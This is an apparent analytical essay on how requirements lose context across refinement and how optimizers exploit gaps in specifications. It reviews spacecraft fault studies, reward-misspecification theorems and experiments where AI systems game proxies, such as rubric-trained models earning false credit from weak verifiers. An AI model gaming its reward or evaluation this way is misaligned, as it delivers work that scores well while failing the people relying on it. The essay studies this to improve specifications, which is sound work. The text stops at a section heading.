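For *Requirements are Slipping Through the Gaps* (2011), Bjarnason, Wnuk and Regnell interviewed nine practitioners at a large software company that develops for a market instead of for one customer. The interviewees linked communication gaps to the scale of the work, the passage of time, the lack of a common view and the way the company made decisions. They described products that failed to meet customers' expectations, quality problems and wasted effort. Because Bjarnason and colleagues set out to study gaps and began with assumptions about their causes,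 the interviews can explain how requirements get lost but don't measure how many get through intact.

Gotel and Finkelstein's *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem* (1994) drew on empirical studies with over 100 practitioners. Traceability is the ability to follow a requirement back to its origin and forward to whatever implements or tests it. Gotel and Finkelstein divided it into two parts, before and after a requirement enters the requirements document. The earlier part connects the requirement to the interviews, meetings and decisions that produced it, and the later part connects it to designs, code and tests. They concluded that most of the problems people blamed on poor traceability came from the earlier part.

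Mars Polar Lander had both kinds of break. The altitude clause was in one requirements document but missing from the next, so a line-by-line comparison could have caught the omission. Comparing the documents would not have revealed the clause's purpose, because neither stated it.

If Gotel and Finkelstein are right, the field has done less about the worse gap. Mucha, Kaufmann and Riehle (2024), in *A systematic literature review of pre-requirements specification traceability*, reviewed 77 articles published between 1992 and 2022 and found many proposed techniques but few evaluations in industrial projects. They report that companies commonly trace requirements to their origins only where regulators demand it for safety-critical systems, because people think it costs too much. Sources such as interview notes and recordings are also harder to link than code and tests, since they come in many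 forms and have little structure.

This evidence shows that most projects keep poor records of where requirements came from. People may still remember the intent, but unrecorded reasons are easy to lose, and nobody can check afterwards how many were lost.

The largest body of self-reports comes from NaPiRE ("Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering"), a series of international surveys. In results that Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues published in 2017, respondents from 228 companies in ten countries chose the most critical problems from a list. Almost half chose incomplete or hidden requirements, which ranked first. Communication flaws between the project team and the customer ranked second.

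Those results are unlikely to come from only a few unlucky teams. But the survey asked each person about problems across a whole project or working environment, so someone who had seen one important requirement lost among several hundred would reasonably give the same answer as someone who had seen fifty lost. "Incomplete" also covers requirements that nobody had thought of. People who build software also have some reason to blame the requirements, which usually came from someone else.

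### Counts of faults in spacecraft software

Fault reports avoid part of this problem, because engineers write them about specific events. Robyn Lutz of JPL used them in two studies of spacecraft. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo probes. Eighty-seven of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors could have had serious or catastrophic effects. Lutz traced each of these from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the process that had made the mistake likely.

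In about half of these safety-related errors (52 percent on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo), the software had a function but carried it out wrongly. The main human mistake behind such errors was failing to recognize or understand the requirements. Nearly half of the safety-related errors with that cause involved missing requirements. Errors without safety implications more often began in the design phase.

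Lutz also found that faults at the interfaces between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams rather than within them. Often the software developers had no documentation of how the hardware behaved. Mars Polar Lander, which flew six years after this study, closely fits this pattern. Mechanical engineers had seen the false signals, but the people writing and reviewing the software had not heard about them.

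Practitioners at NASA reached a similar conclusion in an improvement exercise (NASA, 2013). They traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not to coding errors. But that category combines requirements with design, so we can't tell from it how much intent was lost in refinement.

The later study has clearer denominators. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) covers 463 reports of unexpected behaviour from tests of the two Mars Exploration Rovers, plus nearly 200 critical reports from seven spacecraft in flight. The table lists its main counts alongside Lutz's earlier result and a set of historical failures that Lorraine Prokop of NASA analysed in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*.

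| Study | What they counted | Share with something missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lutz | Safety-related errors on Voyager and Galileo that came from failing to recognize requirements | Nearly half lacked a requirement |
| Lutz and Mikulski, testing | 218 anomalies in the rovers' flight software | 46 (21 percent) involved missing or incomplete requirements |
| Lutz and Mikulski, operations | 44 critical anomalies in flight software after launch | 11 (25 percent) involved missing or incomplete requirements |
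| Prokop | 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly in aerospace | 40 percent involved missing code, including missing requirements |

These figures come from tracing problems back to their causes, so they don't measure the share of refinements that lose context. If a project refined a thousand requirements and lost context in ten, those ten might account for a quarter of its anomalies.

A requirement can also be missing because nobody knew it was needed. All 11 missing requirements that Lutz and Mikulski counted in operations seem to have arisen from things nobody had foreseen. Four compensated for failed or worn hardware, such as a damaged solar array. Seven dealt with unusual events, such as an outflow of debris that temporarily blinded a spacecraft and left its position uncertain. Perhaps someone could have anticipated these events, but there is no sign that anyone did and that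 the knowledge was then lost before it reached the programmers.

The 46 cases from testing are more mixed. Many concerned the timing or starting state of components that had to work together. In one, a component had to wait until a motor finished its first movement. An engineer who knew the motor might have mentioned this if asked, which would make it a failure of elicitation. Or nobody may have known about it before the test. The published counts don't separate these two kinds of case.

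In a smaller group of reports, context was lost even though the requirement was sound and the software met it. One tester expected a data channel to give the current value of a counter, but it gave the highest value reached so far. The software that protected the spacecraft from faults needed to know the worst case, but the tester did not know this. Lutz and Mikulski found five test reports of this general kind that the project resolved by correcting documents, and another 26 in which nobody changed anything, although the same confusion could recur in flight. Those 31 cases, about 7 percent of all the test reports, are probably the closest this literature comes to a count of lost context, though they include only losses that surprised a tester.

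Prokop's 40 percent figure needs similar care, because Prokop asked of each incident whether extra code could have prevented it, and hindsight makes it easy to say yes. In one incident, the software on F-22 fighters failed when the planes crossed the international date line. Prokop doubts that anyone would have written a requirement about the date line in advance, and suggests that a realistic flight test was the better way to find the problem.

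Prokop also judged 16 percent of the 55 incidents, or about nine, to be "unknown-unknowns", which nobody could have discovered beforehand with reasonable effort. Missing code accounted for 40 percent, or 22 incidents. Even if all nine unknown-unknowns were among those 22, reasonable effort might have revealed what was missing in the other 13, or 24 percent of the total. Mars Polar Lander is one of these cases. For the others, we would still have to find out whether anybody had the knowledge at the time.

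### From business goals to rewards

AI developers similarly have to turn a purpose into something a computer can calculate, usually with fewer documents along the way. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas saw this during six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, described in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019). The client referred potential customers with poor credit to car dealers who might finance them, and wanted to send the dealers better leads. What counts as a better lead depends on the dealer and on what happens after the referral. During the project, the question of which leads were better became a question about credit scores, which the team could try to predict.

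Passi and Barocas found that the team and its business colleagues kept renegotiating the problem, and that the available data and methods shaped the result. The participants rarely discussed whether one formulation would be better than another for the people affected. They knowingly accepted a credit score as a stand-in for lead quality because they could work with it. The danger is that someone who was not present will later treat the prediction as a measure of lead quality itself. The study covers only one team, but Passi and Barocas watched the refinement happen instead of reconstructing it after a failure, which is an advantage over most of the other studies.

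Machine-learning practitioners report many of the same difficulties as other software developers. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports on a survey with 188 complete responses from 25 countries. Respondents complained of poor understanding of the business domain, unclear goals, and little customer involvement. Project leaders and data scientists did most of the requirements work, and they most often documented requirements in interactive notebooks, which are files that mix code, results and comments. A notebook can record the reasons for requirements, but it belongs to the person doing the analysis, and stakeholders are unlikely to read it and object.

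The strongest evidence on AI objectives comes from reward functions, the formulas that score a reinforcement learning system. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues collected reward functions from self-driving car research published in leading venues. They devised eight checks for common mistakes, applied them wherever a publication gave enough detail, and found flaws in nearly all of the functions.

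One of the checks is to calculate how often a car could crash before the reward function would rank driving below staying parked. Where Knox and colleagues could calculate this rate, it was far higher than the crash rate of drunk teenage drivers. The designers would all have rejected this trade-off if someone had described it in words, so the intent existed, but they lost it when they chose the numbers.

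Knox and colleagues selected reward functions because leading venues had published them, whether or not a car had misbehaved. Their finding of near-universal flaws is therefore much closer to a rate of faulty refinements than any share of accidents is. However, these were research prototypes, many of which ran only in simulation, and a designer may have knowingly used a crude penalty because it helped the system to learn. Failing one of the checks also does not prove that context was lost, since some flaws are errors of arithmetic or judgment.

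*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) shows how such errors arise even when the designer knows the goal. In its experiment, people with experience of reinforcement learning wrote rewards for a simulated creature on a grid, with food in one place and water in another. The creature could eat only when it was not thirsty, and the true measure of success was how much of the time it was not hungry. Participants assigned a reward to each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

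Booth and colleagues found that experts typically judged each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst separately, by how good it seemed, and so wrote rewards that did not express the task. For example, being hungry but not thirsty seems better than being both, so it gets a moderate reward. But a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time, and a creature that stays beside the water can collect that reward at every step without ever looking for food. Participants also tuned their rewards to the learning algorithm they were testing with, so a reward that worked with one algorithm could fail with another.

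The participants in this experiment were all told the purpose, but they lost the relation between the parts, namely that drinking matters only because it makes eating possible. A fuller record of what the stakeholder wanted would not have helped. They would have needed to see what their numbers implied over many steps.

### What rate the evidence supports

Studies spanning four decades, several methods and quite different kinds of system found that context goes missing in large projects. None measured how often a refinement loses context that somebody had. That would require comparing randomly chosen requirements before and after refinement. The board's comparison of Mars Polar Lander documents resembles part of such a study, but it covered only one function, which the board already suspected.

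A little arithmetic shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose that each refinement has a probability p of losing something important, and that the losses are independent. A project with n refinements then has this chance of at least one loss:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each refinement has a 1 percent chance of losing intent and a project has 300 refinements, the chance of at least one loss is about 95 percent, assuming losses are independent. Nearly every project of that size could truthfully report a lost requirement, even though 99 of every 100 refinements kept what mattered. Real losses are not independent, since a team that communicates badly will lose many things at once, but surveys of projects can still produce alarming results when most individual refinements are sound.

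Reward functions look worse by the same calculation. If writing one takes ten decisions and nine in ten finished functions are flawed, p is about 20 percent for each decision. Those inputs are only illustrative, and not all the flaws that Knox and colleagues found are losses of context. But the presence of flaws in nearly all of these short formulas suggests that turning a purpose into a reward is much less reliable than an ordinary step in engineering a spacecraft.

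Studies that begin with failures leave out the many heavily decomposed systems that work. Voyager and Galileo both reached their planets despite more than 200 safety-related errors during testing. Both Mars Exploration Rovers landed and drove after tests had exposed 46 missing or incomplete requirements in their flight software. *Statistical Software Engineering* (National Academies, 1996) describes how the Space Shuttle's flight software went through repeated releases as its requirements changed to cover new payloads, engine controls and landing sites. These projects lost or lacked requirements at first, and their engineers found many of the gaps by running the system and noticing when it did something they did not want.

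Broad figures on project success don't show how often projects lose intent either. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) mentions international surveys in which fewer than 30 percent of commercial software projects finished on time, within budget and in line with business requirements, but warns that people dispute the numbers. Such a survey would also count a project as a failure if it did everything its customers wanted but finished a month late.

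There is also a bias in the other direction, because fault reports record only the losses that somebody noticed. If the programmers of Mars Polar Lander had cleared the flag out of habit, the altitude clause would still have been missing from their requirements, but nobody would have counted the loss. Lost reasons are even easier to overlook. The board noted the missing clause but treated the remaining requirements as having carried over, although the reason for reading the sensors early had also disappeared.

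The first premise therefore holds in the form "refinement regularly drops context" if "regularly" means that large projects should expect it to happen somewhere, but not if it means that most refinements lose something important or that any given one probably will. For spacecraft software, the firmest figures are that missing or incomplete requirements lay behind about a fifth of the flight-software anomalies in one project's tests and a quarter of the critical ones in flight. An unknown share of those anomalies came from gaps in what anyone knew, rather than from context lost in refinement. For AI rewards, the premise looks stronger, but the evidence comes mainly from one field of research and one small experimental task.

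## Why an optimizer exploits what a specification leaves out

A gap in a specification does no damage until some behaviour exploits it. The third premise is that a strong optimizer finds such gaps and exploits them. We can expect this because whatever a specification leaves out usually takes time, money or computation to provide, and an optimizer that gets no credit for providing it can use those resources to raise its score instead.

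### Three attributes and one budget

Suppose people care about three things, in amounts a, b and c, and each extra unit of any one adds less value than the unit before. Let the true utility be √a + √b + √c, with a fixed total budget of a + b + c = 6. The designer's proxy is √a + √b, which leaves out c, and the optimizer starts with most of the budget allocated to c.

| (a, b, c) | Proxy | True utility | Marginal value of a or b | Marginal value of c |
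|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 4) | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 2.83 | 4.24 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| (3, 3, 0) | 3.46 | 3.46 | 0.29 | Unlimited |

At first, moving budget out of c raises both the proxy and true utility, because a and b are scarce and a little more of either is worth twice as much as a little more of c. True utility reaches the maximum the budget allows at (2, 2, 2), where all three are worth the same at the margin. But the proxy still rises as budget moves out of c, so the optimizer continues past this point and true utility falls. It is back to its starting value of 4 when c reaches about 0.44, and it ends at 3.46.

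Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove general results of this kind about a human who gives a robot an incomplete objective. They assume the following:

- The human cares about L attributes of the world, and the human's utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in each of them.
- A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. This is the shared resource constraint. Each attribute i also has a floor, bᵢ.
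- The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the J attributes that it mentions, and J is less than L.
- The robot moves continuously through feasible states and optimizes completely, so the proxy approaches the highest value that any feasible state allows, or grows without limit if there is no highest value.

Their first theorem is that if the state settles, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute a little, put the freed resources into one the proxy includes, and score higher.

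Ending at the floor need not be bad, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, so their second theorem deals with how bad it can get. They call optimization "u-costly" if complete optimization of the proxy is certain to bring true utility down to u or lower. (If the proxy never settles and only keeps returning towards its maximum, true utility has to keep returning to u or lower.) The theorem says that these two statements are equivalent:

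1. For every u, the set of feasible states with U(s) ≥ u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
2. For every u, every proxy of the kind described and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever the floor bₖ is below B.

Loosely, compactness means that changing the state of the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns ensure this under three further conditions. First, U and C must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. Second, each attribute's marginal utility divided by its marginal use of resources must never rise as the attribute grows, and must tend to zero. Third, the marginal use of resources must stay above some fixed positive amount.

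Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell refer in their abstract to "arbitrarily low overall utility", but true utility can fall that far only if an unmentioned attribute's contribution to it can. In the worked example, c stops at zero, and the designer ends up with 82 percent of the best possible utility. A designer who started at (0, 0, 6), with a true utility of 2.45, would gain from complete optimization. If c contributed its logarithm instead of its square root, true utility would fall without limit as c approached zero. The harm from an omission therefore depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall and how much people mind when it does.

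### Rewards that rank some pair of behaviours differently

A second approach drops the budget and asks whether a proxy could ever prefer the worse of two behaviours. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define this for policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

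J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair, they are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because choosing rooms with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward, although the robot may never clean the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the latter.

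This omission is safe only because the robot has just eight possible policies, one for each set of rooms. If it can also clean a room on some days and not others, the two-room proxy becomes hackable too. A robot that cleans only the attic, every day, earns a daily proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A robot that cleans the attic nine days in ten and the kitchen every day earns an average proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

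Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their result assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every slight variation in its action probabilities. Under these conditions, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial are equivalent. A trivial function gives every policy in the set the same value, and equivalent functions rank all the policies identically. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't avoid the problem, because the set of those policies also contains an open set.

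A finite set of policies does allow an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this second theorem by ruling out a degenerate case in which the policies differ along only one line. It also extends the approach to false beliefs about how the world works. An agent that plans with the right reward but a wrong model of its environment will almost certainly rank some pair of policies wrongly if the set of policies is large. With false beliefs, even a finite set doesn't guarantee an exception. An optimizer can therefore, in principle, exploit both omitted requirements and false domain assumptions.

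These theorems prove only that a misranked pair exists. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also includes harmless disagreements, in which an excellent behaviour scores badly. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly, but a robot is unlikely to come across that behaviour while learning to wash dishes.

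### Contracts are incomplete too

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem in contracts between people for decades. A complete contract would state what an agent receives for every action in every circumstance, and such contracts are routinely impossible to write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties don't intend it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

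Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. Some faulty rewards are plain mistakes, but they consider misspecification in general "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for it instead of treating each case as poor engineering. Their reasons for incompleteness differ in what they imply for requirements work:

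| Why a reward is incomplete | Would better elicitation or records help? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every case | Only for cases that somebody had thought of |
| Thinking through and writing down more cases costs too much | Yes, if the work becomes cheaper or the cases matter more than the designers supposed |
| Nobody can turn the goal into a reward that a system can learn from | Not directly, though people can watch for what the reward omits |
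| Designers expect to revise the reward once they know more | Yes, if the records show what to look out for |

Much of this incompleteness is deliberate, rather than the result of refinement dropping context by accident. The designer of a news feed may know that users' well-being matters and leave it out because no one can measure it. Such cases still support the third premise, since an optimizer responds the same way whether the designer forgot something or left it out on purpose. But they weaken the link to the first premise.

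People manage with incomplete contracts because they fill the gaps from shared norms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the standard example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward includes no penalty for breaking vases. A person paid per box will walk around the vase even if their contract doesn't mention vases. Courts and employers treat "don't break things" as an implied term, and the person would feel guilty for violating it.

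A list of such terms would itself be incomplete. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict what a community would condemn, and that count condemned actions as costs. Language models have read a great deal about what people object to, so they may be fairly good at the prediction. But prediction alone would not stop an optimizer whose score stays the same when the vase breaks. (A related proposal, inverse reward design, has the system treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted.)

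### When an omission does little harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot optimizes only the proxy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for an agent that has partly taken on its designer's goals. Their parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the score, rather than the designer's real goals, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent gives anything the score leaves out a fraction 1 − λ of its true weight.

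When λ is one half in the worked example, the agent maximizes √a + √b + ½√c and settles at about (2.67, 2.67, 0.67). True utility is then 4.08, only 4 percent below the best possible. Wang and Huang prove that an agent of this kind, with limited effort and diminishing returns, never puts more effort into unevaluated qualities than its designer would want, and generally puts in less. They call this inevitable, but the theorem doesn't give the size of the shortfall, which can be small.

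An omission can also do little harm for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent's goals.

A weak search that stops anywhere between (1, 1, 4) and the point where c falls to 0.44 leaves the designer better off than before, but the proxy does not indicate when to stop.

Slack in the budget postpones the harm. Suppose the world starts at (1, 1, 1) with three units of the budget unspent. The optimizer can spend those units first and reach (2.5, 2.5, 1) without reducing c, which raises true utility from 3 to 4.16. It takes from c only if the search continues beyond this point.

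Suppose the attributes are linked, so that every unit of a brings a unit of c and uses budget for both. An optimizer of √a + √b then stops at (1, 4, 1), where true utility is 4. It puts too much into b, but it can't cut c without also cutting a. Wang and Huang likewise conclude that correlation between qualities weakens the distortion but doesn't remove it unless the correlation is perfect.

Attributes that normally move together can stop doing so under optimization. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal was to shorten everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But the self-driving cars optimized for average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed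 freely while cars on the ramps stood still. Total commuting time rose to about 25 times its ordinary level.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a correlation can be trusted. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under ordinary behaviour, and let D measure how far the optimized behaviour departs from it. (D is the chi-squared divergence between how often each policy takes each action in each state.) With gains in units of ordinary standard deviations, the bound is:

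true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D))

The subtracted term is what the designer risks by departing from ordinary behaviour. For the same departure, it is about twice as large at a correlation of 0.5 as at 0.9. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalized such departures in training, the self-driving cars cut commuting time to about half its ordinary level. That result used the best of several penalty strengths, which a designer who can't measure the true reward would have trouble identifying. The bound also requires that the optimized policy never do anything that ordinary behaviour rules out, so it would offer no protection against an exploit that no person would ever try.

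### How often optimization goes too far

Worst-case theorems can't show how often failures occur. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate this by experiment in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Goodhart's law is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The researchers generated many small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, and randomly drew a true reward and a series of proxies for each. They then optimized each proxy under increasing pressure.

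In one study, the true reward first rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, an effect the study describes as "common (albeit not universal)". The figure depends heavily on which environments and proxies were sampled, and a random reward is not much like a person's attempt to express a goal. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues that used proxies designed by people, where optimization led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Those designers were deliberately building faulty proxies, so this result doesn't show how often reward hacking occurs naturally either.

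The score can be written as M = G + ξ, where G is what people want and ξ is the discrepancy between G and the score. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that whether the options with very high M lead to good or bad outcomes depends critically on how often ξ takes extreme values. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) extended the analysis to cases in which G and ξ are related in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

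If the goal G and the discrepancy ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more than ξ, G keeps rising with the score, so a stronger optimizer helps the designer. For example, if G has twice the variance of ξ and the two are independent, about two thirds of any very high score comes from G. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which extreme discrepancies are much more common than under a bell curve and tend to come with low values of G. In that case, selecting ever higher scores drives the expected value of G towards zero. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the top-scoring options in such cases are increasingly ones whose discrepancy is much larger than their value of G.

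The key-value store that kept no data seems closer to this second kind, because its very high score came from one unusual program that a short or weak search would probably have missed. The number of omissions may matter less than whether some available behaviour can exploit one of them to get a very large score. Designers can rarely know in advance whether such a behaviour exists, because they don't see G or ξ separately.

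So the third premise holds under three conditions. A strong optimizer will exploit an omission if doing so frees resources or otherwise raises its score, if it can separate the omitted thing from what the specification rewards, and if nothing else in its training or surroundings leads it to preserve the omitted thing. The theorems don't show how often real specifications and optimizers meet these conditions.

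### Whether better specifications are still worth the effort

Wang and Huang come close to suggesting that, for AI agents that use tools, improving a specification is futile because it will always be incomplete. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and each pair that interacts adds something that could go wrong. If evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities that anyone checks tends to zero. Wang and Huang conclude that the severity of hacking grows without bound. But their count gives a trivial interaction the same weight as a vital one, and a falling share of checked qualities need not mean a large loss if the unchecked ones hardly matter.

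They also reject judging an agent's whole performance with a single overall score, because one number provides only one dimension of feedback. This seems mistaken. The true utility in the worked example, √a + √b + √c, is a single number, and an agent that maximizes it goes directly to (2, 2, 2). One number is enough if it reflects everything people care about in the right proportions. The hard part is finding a judge who can produce such a number, and experiments that compare rubrics with holistic judgment bear on this.

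Wang and Huang themselves recommend wider evaluation of the riskiest qualities, along with training that makes agents share the designer's goals. An example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows why wider coverage can help even if it stays incomplete. A content recommendation system has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If none of them can fall below zero, complete optimization leads to these results:

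| Attributes in the proxy | Final true utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 |

Every incomplete proxy causes some loss, but each added attribute reduces it. The reductions are this regular only because the four attributes are interchangeable. If community well-being could fall much further than the others, a proxy that includes only the other three might be worse than one that includes only well-being.

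Adding whatever is easiest to measure can also backfire. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on agents with several tasks, only some of which are measurable. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. By the same reasoning, an AI designer would sometimes do better to leave out, or reward only weakly, something easy to score.

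Limiting the optimizer can reduce the harm from an incomplete objective, but completing the objective can help more. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of pandemic policy, the proxy omitted the political cost of some decisions. Ordinary policy had a true reward of −12.3, while optimizing the proxy without restraint produced −29.6. Adding the best penalty on unusual behaviour improved the result to −10.2, but training on the true reward, which included the political cost, reached −2.7.

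If people can't add the omitted attribute to the score, they can still revise the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for people to keep up. At regular intervals, the human writes a new proxy for the attributes that currently have the highest marginal value. True utility then rises at each step until the top k + 1 attributes have equal marginal value, where k is the number of attributes the proxy can include. In the worked example, that happens at (2, 2, 2).

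Doing this requires knowing that c exists, roughly what it is worth, and that the original proxy was a good guide only while a and b were scarce. If a designer wrote that down, later colleagues would have a reason to look at c before the optimizer used it up, even if they never found a way to score it.

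## Experiments with rubrics: splitting quality into criteria

Rubrics are the closest counterpart in AI training to requirements decomposition, and a rubric for a single medical question can have thirty criteria. Researchers can measure how far a rubric's total score has drifted from overall quality by asking judges to assess the same answers without the rubric.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

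Training on a rubric repeats the following steps many times.

1. A person or a language model writes criteria for a question. Criteria for things to avoid get negative weights.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the question.
3. A verifier, usually another language model, reads each answer and decides whether each criterion holds (g = 1) or not (g = 0).
4. A formula turns these verdicts into one reward per answer.
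5. The training algorithm makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

The usual formula is a weighted sum. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it so that the result lies between 0 and 1:

R = (sum of w × g over positive criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over negative criteria) / (sum of all |w|)

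A rubric for answering a parent's question about a feverish baby might have four criteria: the answer tells the parent to see a doctor today (weight 5), mentions fluids (3), names a likely infection (3), and recommends an unnecessary scan (−1). An answer that only tells the parent to see a doctor scores (5 + 1)/12 = 0.50. An answer that mentions fluids and names a likely infection but never mentions a doctor scores (3 + 3 + 1)/12 = 0.58, so training would favour it.

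The weights a rubric's writer chooses may also differ from the ones that take effect. Some systems replace the yes-or-no verdict with a continuous score for how confident the judge is. If that score typically rises by 20 when one criterion holds and by 5 when another does, the first counts four times as much even if the writer weighted them equally. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, found large differences of this kind, but equalizing them using correct labels made the results worse. On one dataset, the share of answer groups that a small judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent, partly because the rescaling magnified the noise in criteria with small score differences. Capping how far any one criterion could separate two answers worked better.

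### Faulty verifiers and faulty rubrics

A model can score well on a rubric with a poor answer if the verifier misapplies the criteria or if the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish these two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical and science questions, and assessed its answers with a panel of three much stronger models from different companies. They counted a verifier failure when the panel disagreed with the training verifier after both had applied the same rubric to the same answers. When the panel's verdict with the rubric differed from its verdict without one, they attributed the difference to the rubric's design.

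The exploitation rate tracks verifier failure over time. It is the weighted share of credits the model newly gained on rubric criteria since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier, that all three panel members rejected. It probably understates the problem, since one lenient panel member is enough to keep a false credit out of the count.

| Training verifier | Agreement with the panel before training (medicine, science) | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
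|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 83%, 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-verifier run in medicine, about two thirds of the model's apparent new learning was false credit. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in false credit.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three groups of similar size:

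- *Partial satisfaction* (36 percent): the criterion asks for several things and the verifier accepts some of them, for example a drug's name without the dose.
- *Implicit content* (35 percent): the answer never makes the required statement, but the verifier infers it from context.
- *Imprecise matching* (29 percent): the verifier accepts a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the required claim.

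The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. In each case the criterion already ruled out the answer, so the error didn't come from lost context. These errors are evidence against the premise that the dropped context would have ruled out the exploits. The remedy for them is a better verifier or stopping training earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the same model was to write them without it. In all four runs, this likelihood closely followed the panel's score and peaked within 100 training steps of the score's peak, while the weak verifier's reward was still rising at the end. But the method measures how well a model has absorbed the rubric, so it is unlikely to reveal that the rubric itself is bad.

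That fault appeared even with the strong verifier. In medicine, the panel's models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

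Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation based on what the rubrics contained. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. During training, the model satisfied more of the inclusion criteria (from 27.6 to 42.5 percent) and slightly fewer of the criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. Its answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This resembles the model of omitted attributes, with the reader's attention as the resource that the optimizer uses up. Listing every way an answer can ramble or mislead is harder than listing the facts it should mention.

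### The same criteria, combined differently

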